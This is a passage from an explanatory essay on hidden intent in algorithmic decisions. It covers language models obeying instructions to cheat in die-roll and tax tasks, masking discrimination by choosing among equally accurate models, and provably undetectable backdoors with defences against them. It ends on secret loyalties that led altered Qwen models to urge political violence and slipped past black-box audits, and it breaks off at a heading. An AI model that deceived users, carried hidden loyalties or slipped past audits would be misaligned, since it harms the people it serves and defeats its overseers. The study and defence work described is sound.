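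The outright ban worked best when placed at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations of message and placement that made the three newer models mostly honest, while GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six. In the tax task, every message at the end of the request made all the models except Llama 3.3 mostly honest. A reminder in the system prompt that misreporting income was dishonest had no significant effect.

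The researchers acknowledge that this safeguard is weak because nobody who wants a model to cheat will add a sentence forbidding it. Someone else would have to add the ban and would need to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid. For example, the shop manager's company could forbid charges for unordered extras, but the model might find another way to overcharge people.

A manager's clerks may refuse her instruction, stall or ask what she means. If they ask, she must either answer honestly or tell a lie they may remember. Replacing them with a model that usually complies removes these obstacles, even if she gives it the same instruction she would have given them.

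### How observers judge harm done through an algorithm

Plausible deniability also depends on how people judge the outcome. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies in which participants read about hiring that was biased against women. In one, an audit of a fictional technology company had traced the bias to the first stage of screening. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which accounted for the difference in outrage in the statistical analysis.

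The first 240 participants in that study showed no significant difference, so the researchers openly registered a larger sample and continued to about 800. Extending a study after a weak result calls for some caution, but they found the same pattern in five further studies, one of them with about 1,500 people in Britain. The pattern also appeared among employees of Norwegian technology companies, where the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain it.

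In another of the eight studies, men read that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. They rated its liability at 67 out of 100 when a person had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had. Bigman and colleagues do not call this difference a mistake. Nothing in the story suggested that anybody had set up the algorithm to reject women, so the men could reasonably doubt that the company intended to discriminate. An insider who hides a real intention to discriminate benefits from the same doubt.

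The company itself may get less protection than the liability ratings suggest. Before they knew of any bias, participants in a different study were more outraged at the company if it used an algorithm to screen applicants. After they learned about the bias, the use of an algorithm made no significant difference to their outrage.

Money measures blame more directly than a rating scale does. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve puzzles that determined another participant's pay. Each person could submit their own answers or rely on an agent, which was another participant for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to four euros.

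After a bad result, people who had relied on the algorithm received about 44 cents more than people who had used their own answers. People who had relied on another person received only about 10 cents more, which was not a statistically significant difference. Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether the gain from relying on the algorithm was larger, so this is weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to a person. The harm in the study was also an honest error. Participants did not seem to anticipate the advantage, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

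Later results are mixed. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025), people could pay to punish others who had acted selfishly. They punished less harshly when the selfish person had received selfish advice, but it did not matter whether the advice came from an AI system or a human. Observers held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's. The AI may have offered no extra protection from punishment because advice leaves the final decision to the person who receives it.

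*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported the opposite result about prejudice. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Yochanan Bigman had also led the work on outrage, so a difference in research teams cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

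In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports about discrimination against women. In both countries, participants thought the discrimination was less threatening to women when AI systems were responsible than when people were. They were equally willing to protest, donate or sign a petition in either case, but no more willing than participants who had read about an unrelated subject, so the reports may have been too weak to make anyone more willing to act.

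In the experiment most relevant to hidden intent, Bigman and colleagues varied what participants knew about an algorithm's makers. When the makers worked for a company known for treating women badly, participants were as outraged as they were at a human recruiter, with averages of 5.83 and 5.85 on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.52 when participants had no information about the makers, and 4.96 when women had founded the company and it was known for treating women well. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been reacting partly to the company rather than the algorithm. Even so, the lender's insider would probably attract the least suspicion at a company admired for its fairness.

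## Discrimination hidden in ordinary design choices

Barocas returned to the danger Croll had described when he wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* with the lawyer Andrew Selbst (Barocas and Selbst, 2014). The essay, which the *California Law Review* published in 2016, discusses masking but is mostly about unintentional discrimination. Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data, can disadvantage a group because of how people define the problem, which past cases they use, how much detail they record, or which inputs happen to predict the outcome.

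Barocas and Selbst argue that a prejudiced person can cause any of these accidental problems on purpose. A computer learns the same rule from skewed examples whether carelessness or malice skewed them, because it treats the examples as correct. Their joint testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, describes the most obvious kind of masking (Barocas and Selbst, 2015, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*). An employer looks for reliable but obscure proxies for a characteristic it isn't allowed to consider, then bases its hiring on them.

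### What each route changes and what record it leaves

The choice of target changes who counts as a good applicant. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) mentions a healthcare system that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. A patient whose care had cost little would then seem less needy than an equally ill patient whose care had been expensive. This choice leaves a fairly clear record because builders have to write the target into the code, though the code does not show which other targets they considered. If a lender has kept its data, an outsider can still train another model to predict, say, full repayment instead of profit per loan, and count how many refusals change.

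A model trained on biased labels repeats old judgements, but the labels stay in the data, where an investigator can compare them with facts. If a lender's underwriters gave borrowers from one group worse grades, but those borrowers repaid as often as better-graded borrowers from another group, the grades were too harsh. The insider's role is harder to establish, because they may only have reused a file that colleagues made years earlier.

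An unrepresentative sample mainly changes who suffers from the model's mistakes, and if the neglected group is small, overall accuracy may stay almost the same. The evidence of how the sample was chosen is the instruction that selected the training data and the rows it left out. An investigator can put those rows back and retrain the model, unless the company has deleted them under an ordinary retention policy.

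A change to a decision threshold is much easier to reconstruct than a decision not to collect data, which nobody has to write down. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeds 20 per cent, and an employee lowers the limit to 15 per cent. If 600 applicants fall between the two limits and 300 of them belong to a group that makes up a fifth of all applicants, that group receives half of the new refusals. The lender's system will normally store both limits and the date of the change, often with the employee's name. Anyone who has the scores can recount the decisions under the old limit.

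### Inputs that stand in for a group

*How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?*, a UMass blog post by computer scientists, describes an invented company whose hiring model is trained on biased past decisions and uses race directly. When the company removes race and retrains, the new model starts to use whether applicants attended a public or a private university as a proxy for race.

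*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) uses divorce to show how a statistician could recognise a pure proxy. US law forbids lenders to refuse a loan because of marital status. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts default from a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts, each of which provides half of the model's predictive power. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the power of both original inputs falls to zero, which means they had predicted default only by indicating who was divorced. If they had contained separate information about repayment, they would have kept some of their power.

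Real inputs are rarely so clear-cut. The software company Evolv found that how far employees lived from work was one of the best predictors of whether they would leave. It dropped this input because racial groups often live in different areas, so distance could be closely related to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst, who recount the case, say there is no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer can justify it. A company that kept using distance might have been masking discrimination or might only have wanted employees who stayed.

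A model's ordinary documentation lists its inputs, and someone with data on group membership can measure how closely each input correlates with membership in a group. A builder looking for an obscure proxy has to make the same comparison, perhaps using guesses about people's race, and the analysis may survive in the company's files. It would be ambiguous evidence of intent, though, because an honest builder makes the same comparison to find inputs to remove.

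### Two models with the same accuracy

The lender's insider could leave all of these choices alone and act only when the company picks its final model. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 80 per cent of each group would repay. That makes 6,400 creditworthy applicants in group A and 1,600 in group B. The lender has two candidate models, with these results:

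| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Approved but would not repay | 500 | 500 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused, group A | 400 of 6,400 (6.25%) | 200 of 6,400 (3.1%) |
| Creditworthy applicants refused, group B | 100 of 1,600 (6.25%) | 300 of 1,600 (18.75%) |

Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 moves 200 wrongful refusals from group A to group B, which makes a creditworthy applicant from group B six times as likely to be turned down as one from group A. The two models are equally accurate. Both approve 8,000 people, of whom 500 will fail to repay, so the lender should earn about the same from either if the loans are of similar size. The insider can choose Model 2 and truthfully tell the credit committee that no other candidate was more accurate.

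The lender is unlikely to discover the problem from its later results, because the 300 creditworthy people it refuses in group B never get a chance to repay. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that this makes ordinary measures of accuracy unreliable once a lender is using a model. The lender can still compare how often it approves each group. To check for wrongful refusals, it has to use past applicants whose outcomes it knows, who are mostly people it approved.

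### Why equally accurate models disagree

Models 1 and 2 are invented, but model multiplicity is common in practice. Black and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models make different predictions for some people, as the lender's two models do. In procedural multiplicity, equally accurate models work differently inside, for example by using different inputs, and this can happen even when all their predictions match. In one experiment that Black and colleagues cite, two credit models made the same prediction for every applicant, but one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments.

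That experiment is worrying because a developer could remove a forbidden input, point to its absence, and still refuse the same applicants. Those applicants would find the decision harder to challenge because the remaining inputs would look harmless or even sensible.

Better models may not remove this freedom. In theory, each prediction task has a single best predictor for the inputs available, and models close enough to it must agree with one another, but Black and colleagues argue that real models are still far from that point. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which are also more sensitive to accidents of training, such as the random starting values. A more accurate kind of model can therefore produce more disagreement about individuals.

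Multiplicity may already affect credit scores. Black and colleagues quote a study of 500,000 files in which the three US credit bureaus' scores differed by at least 50 points for 29 per cent of consumers. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary assessment. If the bureaus had similar information and were all trying to predict default, much of the difference probably came from multiplicity and could have arisen without anyone at a bureau wanting a particular consumer to score badly.

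Accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why a lender uses one model over another. Black and colleagues suggest that developers write a "meta-rule" listing the other conditions a model must meet and the reasons for them. Their example for a loan model includes near-equal true positive rates across groups, meaning that creditworthy people in each group have about the same chance of approval. Model 1 approves 93.75 per cent of creditworthy applicants in both groups. Model 2 approves 96.9 per cent in group A and 81.25 per cent in group B, so it would fail this condition. If several models met all the conditions, the lender could pick one at random so that the insider would not make the final choice.

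If a lender wrote its conditions after seeing the candidate models, the conditions would protect it much less, because an insider could suggest ones that Model 2 already met.

### Choosing the measure as well as the model

Anyone who has to show that a model is fair must also choose how to measure fairness. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes people who report the measures on which a model does well and suppress the others. The lender's figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose that, under both models, 400 of the 500 borrowers who fail to repay are from group A and 100 are from group B. Model 2 then approves 82.5 per cent of all applicants from group A and 70 per cent from group B.

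A rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, which UMass explains for hiring, is that a protected group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for other groups. Model 2 meets this rule because group B's approval rate is about 85 per cent of group A's. Its approved borrowers also repay at nearly the same rate, 93.9 per cent in group A and 92.9 per cent in group B. A report containing only these figures would be true but would omit that the model wrongly refuses 18.75 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 3.1 per cent in the other.

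People can also disagree in good faith about how to measure fairness. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. *Fairness Hacking* uses the dispute to illustrate the problem but says nobody can assert that either side engaged in the practice intentionally.

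*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes multiverse analysis as a defence, in which developers run many plausible combinations of design choices and report all the results instead of just one. If most of the lender's reasonable models wrongly refused about 6 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group, Model 2 would stand out, and the lender would have to explain why it had chosen that model.

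In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how far a person with a stake in the result could exploit equally accurate models. The person could train many defensible models and keep one that gives the answer they want, or directly alter the numbers inside a finished model. On four standard research datasets, two of them about credit, the researchers found that direct alteration could reverse the decision on any chosen individual, with a single exception, while keeping the model's performance within 1 per cent of the original. Selecting among trained models had smaller effects but could still reverse decisions in a large share of cases. Judging models by several performance measures reduced the effects of selection but did not eliminate them.

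A black-box audit, in which the auditor can only query the model, does not reveal whether developers altered the model or selected it from several. A white-box audit, in which the auditor can also inspect the weights, code or training data, can expose an altered model, because running the disclosed code produces the original one. It does not expose selection, because the disclosed code did produce the chosen model. Chou and colleagues conclude that auditors would also need a preregistered plan for how the developers would search among models. They assume that developers will avoid outright lies for fear of the penalties, as anyone who wants plausible deniability probably would.

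An auditor could thus retrain Model 2 from scratch, get exactly the same model and find nothing wrong with how the lender built it. The useful evidence would be the discarded Model 1 and its results, if anyone had kept them. The experiments mostly concern decisions about individuals, so they do not establish how large a gap between racial groups an insider could produce just by choosing among models. Chou and colleagues also warn that an AI coding agent told to compare models and optimise some measure might make such a self-serving selection by itself. A company's records could then contain a biased choice that no employee had planned.

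### A duty to look for a fairer model

An applicant from group B may not need to prove what the insider intended. US disparate impact law covers neutral practices that have unjustified unequal effects. An applicant can win such a case by producing a less discriminatory alternative that serves the business equally well. Model 1 would be a good candidate, but the applicant would have to find it.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies in housing, employment and credit should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models and use what they find. They say that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it without a dedicated search. Under their proposal, a company defending a model with unequal effects in court would have to show that it had searched beforehand,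 and regulators would make the search a normal part of building a model.

This would weaken the insider's excuse that no candidate was more accurate than Model 2, because the lender would also have to say whether an equally accurate model wrongly refused fewer people from group B. A proper search would also leave a record of Model 1, and anyone who rejected it would need to give a reason.

Fagan is more sceptical about making companies search for fairer models. He finds it hard to imagine how a defendant could have an incentive to make a costly search, let alone how anyone could trust it to do so. He would leave the search to the people who sue, if they can get the data to test models. Among equally accurate models, he would favour the one that relies least on proxies. For example, if two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses applicants' postcodes, the lender should use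 the other. The lender example supports his doubt about trust, because the employee in charge of the search could be the insider who hopes not to find a fairer model.

But if the search is left to plaintiffs, Laufer and colleagues show that someone can almost always construct a model that beats the company's on existing data. For example, a rule could approve everyone whom the old records list as having repaid, along with every recent applicant. As long as no two applicants are identical, the rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and treats the groups equally in the recent ones, but it only stores a list, so it is useless for deciding about the next applicant. Courts therefore cannot rely on measured results alone. They have to judge whether a proposed model would work for new applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original, which Laufer and colleagues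 call a standard of "reasonableness".

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a less discriminatory model without losing performance is, in general, "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A company might object that nobody can search all possible models, but Laufer and colleagues argue that the difficulty is unlikely to matter much in practice, because a company needs only a better model, not the best one. In their tests, randomly generating alternative models of the same type sometimes reduced the gap between groups on new data, in some cases without reducing performance.

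In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues question how much a company can improve fairness by choosing among equally good models. The possible ways of sharing out loans or jobs far outnumber the models a company is likely to compare. For instance, there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. A lender could therefore search its models honestly and still miss a fairer set of approvals.

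### How often people do this on purpose

Barocas and Selbst doubted that masking was common, writing in their essay that discrimination through data mining is "almost always" unintentional. In their testimony they called fears of masking technically well founded but "less in need of attention" than accidental discrimination. Most cases of employment discrimination are already hard to prove, so a consciously prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it in a complicated and expensive way. A manager who doesn't want to hire women can interview several, hire a man and say he was a better fit. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise note that the ambiguity of human decisions makes it extraordinarily hard for the legal system to determine whether someone has discriminated.

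This argument is strong for an employer who hires by interview but weaker for a lender whose model handles 10,000 applications, because the insider never meets the applicants and might attract attention by overriding the model hundreds of times. Masking has also become easier. Black and colleagues noted in 2022 that trying many versions of a model is already standard practice, so an insider may only have to choose from a list that co-workers have prepared. The insider may need to deceive those co-workers as well as a court, which an openly prejudiced refusal would not do.

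Still, there seems to be no well-documented public case in which a court or regulator established that someone built or chose a machine learning model in order to discriminate while hiding that purpose. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, for example, did not establish any such plan. Discussions of masking rely mainly on hypothetical examples and demonstrations with research data.

Researchers have documented unequal results without establishing whether anyone intended them. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) describes three studies of online advertising. Google searches for names associated with African Americans produced more advertisements for criminal background checks than searches for names associated with white people. Users identified as male saw more advertisements for a coaching service that promoted highly paid jobs. An advertisement for jobs in science and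 technology was far less likely to reach women than men. Kim says these results did not necessarily come from intentional bias.

Kim sees nothing conceptually new in masking, where a prejudiced employer hides behind a biased model, but expects it to be difficult to prove. Companies treat their algorithms as proprietary and their personnel records as confidential, so outsiders can study advertisements much more easily than hiring or lending decisions. The lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that masking is rare. Redlining gives some reason to expect that people will attempt it, since banks used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race long before machine learning.

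## Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor can leave the number of approvals in each group almost unchanged, because the model handles ordinary applications as it would without the backdoor and produces harmful outputs only when an input contains the trigger. An insider who instead chooses the less fair of two equally accurate models changes hundreds of decisions, which anyone who can count approvals by group might notice.

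*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, called Snoogle, to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on applications the bank kept back for testing. But Snoogle has built it so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse. The bank's spot checks would almost certainly miss this, since hardly anyone would submit such an application by accident. If some of these borrowers failed to repay, the losses would look like the mistakes that every credit model makes.

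### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Researchers had mostly used the word "undetectable" loosely. One group would hide a backdoor, another would find a way to detect it, and someone would then hide the next one better. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to prove that a backdoor could be undetectable, so they needed an exact definition of the word.

Suppose honest training on some data produces a model h. A dishonest trainer instead produces an altered model, h*, and a secret key. Given any input x, whoever holds the key can quickly find a very similar input x′ for which h* returns the output they want. If the model can only approve or refuse, h*(x′) is the opposite of h*(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h* from a model that honest training would have produced. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of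 the size of the model. The altered model must be about as accurate as an honest one, or a simple accuracy test would distinguish them.

Honestly trained models also make strange mistakes when someone changes an input slightly. Anyone can look for these inputs, called adversarial examples, but using a backdoor requires a key. A backdoor can also work with much smaller changes. For an input of d numbers, the changes that cause mistakes in an honestly trained model typically have a size of around √d, whereas a backdoor needs only about d^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, those sizes are 100 and about 2.5. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer could even backdoor a model that honest training would have made immune to adversarial examples, and no efficient test would reveal the loss of immunity.

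### When the auditor can only query the model

Software companies use digital signatures to show that an update comes from them. The company signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can alter any model so that the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a valid signature. An ordinary loan application has practically no chance of containing one.

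An auditor who can only submit applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the altered model and the original differ. Reading the altered model's code would not help. Similarly, a customer who buys several doctored applications from the trainer cannot learn from them how to doctor another.

This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is among the safest assumptions in the field, since most everyday cryptography also depends on it.

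Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the signature check from someone who can read the model's code and weights, although they think a trainer could sometimes disguise it. A white-box auditor who found the check could not trigger the backdoor without the key, but might not need to, because a credit model has no ordinary reason to check signatures. The check would be much better evidence of intent than a skewed sample or a convenient threshold, which honest lenders also have.

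The bank might try to remove the backdoor by training the model further on its own loan data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can modify any neural network, without making it much larger, so that further training by the standard method does not change it at all. But a bank that saw no change after retraining would have good reason to investigate.

### When the auditor can read everything

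Another proof gives the auditor every number in the model and all the training data, and the auditor still cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. This proof covers far fewer models. Its main example is a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces models of this form:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

Here x is the list of facts about an applicant, and a positive total could mean approval. The computer draws g and b at random and then keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights w. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and procedure, but the supposedly random numbers contain a pattern that only the key holder knows.

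This gives the trainer strong plausible deniability, because training often involves random numbers and nobody expects an engineer to justify them. As with the lender's Model 2, repeating the training with the same numbers would reveal nothing wrong. Even a mathematical proof that the trainer had run the agreed procedure on the agreed data would help only if it also covered where the random numbers came from. To prevent this, the bank could supply the numbers itself, or several parties could generate them together.

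An investigator would have to look for evidence of intent outside the model, and the trainer's customers would be a good place to start. The key holder makes the same small change to every input, so anyone who compared one altered application with its original could work out the change and apply it to others. A single borrower who talked might therefore expose the whole scheme. The signature backdoor could not be exposed in this way.

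The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and the problem is to find a grid point unusually close to the centre. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier result that spotting the hidden pattern is at least as hard as solving this problem approximately for arbitrary lattices. They also give a version of the proof for another simple kind of network. This version instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint signal affecting only a few of many variables.

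Both versions concern networks with a single hidden layer of computing units between input and output, while modern language models have many more. Engineers also usually adjust a network's random starting values during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would survive that. They call the construction a proof of concept, but conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer has to assume it might contain a backdoor.

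Later researchers have tried to extend these guarantees. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports backdoors that no test could detect, however much computing power the auditor had. It also discusses earlier work that covers some language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals very little about how it works. That method is still far too inefficient to use in practice.

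### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI model, that solves some lattice problems much faster than researchers had thought possible. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", roughly n^(log n), where n measures the size of the problem. That makes it far slower than an efficient algorithm but vastly faster than an exponential one. For n = 1,024, ignoring constants, n³ is about 10⁹, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

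The new attack targets structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignore this regularity, while the new one exploits it in lattices far larger than those in current encryption standards. The white-box proof relies on the difficulty of problems on arbitrary lattices, including unstructured ones, so a faster method for structured lattices does not undermine it.

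CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. It also reports no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before he had seen the paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson likewise called the generic problems "apparently still standing". The paper's title also mentions "integral lattices", which can be unstructured, so the reassurance about unstructured lattices depends on CIRG's assessment of what the algorithm can do.

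The November results therefore leave the white-box proof intact and perhaps slightly better supported. They don't affect the black-box proof, which needs only one-way functions. If someone found a fast method for arbitrary lattices, the white-box guarantee would no longer hold, and auditors might gain a way to look for the hidden pattern.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking for germs, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 proofs.

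The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. Instead of asking for 37 + 45 directly, a user can pick a random number, say 62, and ask for 37 + 62, which gives 99, and for 45 − 62, which gives 83 because the program wraps around from 0 to 99. The user then asks for 99 + 83. If all three replies are correct, which happens about 61 per cent of the time, the result is 82, the right answer. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, which is almost certain to be right, without learning which questions the program gets wrong.

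The trainer of a backdoored model can corrupt its answers for selected inputs, but corrupting the answers for many ordinary inputs would reduce the model's accuracy and alert the client. A defender can therefore query the model on random inputs, most of which it will answer correctly, and combine the results into an answer for the input that matters. This works only if the correct answers for different inputs are related in a known way, as they are for addition problems.

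Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that the approach works for three kinds of task:

- The right answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The defender corrects the model's answer for one input at a time.
- The right answer is close to a polynomial, which can also include powers and products of the inputs. The defender again corrects one answer at a time.
- The right answer is yes or no and is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Here the defender gets a whole clean model.

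The defender only needs to query the model, not trust it. The defense requires assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Nobody knows whether loan repayment, for instance, is close enough to a function that meets these assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might eventually work on real models.

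These cleaning methods guarantee that the cleaned answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. An applicant can still get a wrong answer, but the person who planted the backdoor can no longer choose which applicants get one.

The 2022 paper suggested a simpler defence called smoothing, in which the defender averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This works only if the backdoor changes the input less than the defender does. It also fails against some other tricks. In one example from the 2024 paper, the US tax authority buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns, and the supplier has secretly built in a list of favoured people whose returns always pass. The supplier can corrupt the answers for every return resembling a favoured person's, so the defender would only be averaging corrupted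 answers. The newer method instead draws its questions from the whole population.

A bank that cleaned every model it bought would protect itself but would never learn whether a supplier had cheated. To hold anyone responsible, it would need to keep the original models.

### When a model serves someone in secret

A language model that summarises files, gives advice and writes software has many more ways to favour somebody than a loan classifier, which can only approve or refuse applications. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls this actor the "principal", though "beneficiary" is clearer. The beneficiary could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor.

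They compare loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger fixed in advance to a model that continually judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action-space breadth runs from one prescribed action to whatever the model thinks would help. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan files, and the beneficiary is a construction company:

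| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | A code word in a file makes the model rate the applicant as low risk. | A code word makes the model look for the best way to use that file to help the company. |
| **Broad activation** | Whenever the company comes up, the model adds the same favourable sentence. | The model looks for opportunities in every file and might exaggerate the weaknesses of a competitor. |

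The code word that always produces a low-risk rating is an ordinary backdoor. An investigator who discovers the word can type it in and watch the rating change. A model with the broadest kind of loyalty may have no such word. It might criticise a competitor in one file but not in the next, because a senior manager will read that one. Each criticism might be reasonable on its own, so an investigator would have to compare how the model treats many companies in similar circumstances.

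These loyalties are secret, unlike preferences that a company states openly. Some AI companies publish a model spec, a document that sets out how their model should behave. If a spec told the model to put the company's commercial interests first, customers could object or buy something else, and regulators could respond. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties. They argue that secret loyalties need technical defences because people can't object to a preference they don't know about.

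A secret loyalty differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model develops harmful tendencies that nobody wanted. A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so defenders can list the people and organisations with the means and motive to corrupt a model, then check whether the model favours any of them.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place secret loyalties at the sophisticated end of a range of attacks. They place general political bias at the other end and consider it the least worrying, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. If a model praises one government in every conversation, testers will have plenty of examples.

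### An experiment on three models

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty. They made three versions of Qwen-2.5, a freely downloadable language model, loyal to a particular politician. The versions had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take extreme action, such as political violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

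Each of the three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met the condition. When the researchers substituted another politician, it appeared in at most one conversation in a hundred. When the politician was right but the user's views did not meet the condition, it appeared in at most one in forty. Another language model scored the conversations and sometimes wrongly marked them as showing the loyalty, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

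Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking inside them. They used five sets of fixed tests, including direct questions about loyalty, and an automated auditor called Petri, an AI agent that holds its own conversations with a model. They gave the auditors five different amounts of information:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection by each fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
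| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the beneficiary's name | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the beneficiary | Treated as a check, not a real audit |

Petri did no better at the first three levels. Its scores for the loyal models were close to those for untouched versions of Qwen, and the loyalty never appeared in its conversations. Knowing who benefited helped the fixed tests more than knowing when the loyalty activated. But even the most successful combination at level 4, direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, succeeded only five times in 30.

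The samples are small, so zero detections in 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of about one in ten. But the zeros recurred for every model and every fixed test at the first three levels, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

At level 5, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the loyal models, but the smallest untouched model produced loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent of its conversations. Some models will say alarming things when pushed hard enough, even if nobody has tampered with them, so an auditor has to compare the suspected beneficiary with similar people. When Lamerton and Roger did this for the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed tests drew out apparent loyalty to the real beneficiary 18 per cent of the time, and to four other politicians 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

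In principle, an auditor could repeat this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and condition, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the auditor would need 100,000. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely suspects.

The loyalty also did not appear reliably in conversations unlike those used in training, so the auditors may sometimes have missed it because the model was not acting on it. A model with such an unreliable loyalty might also do less harm in ordinary use. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more dependable, but their experiment does not show what an audit would find in that case.

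### What the training data revealed

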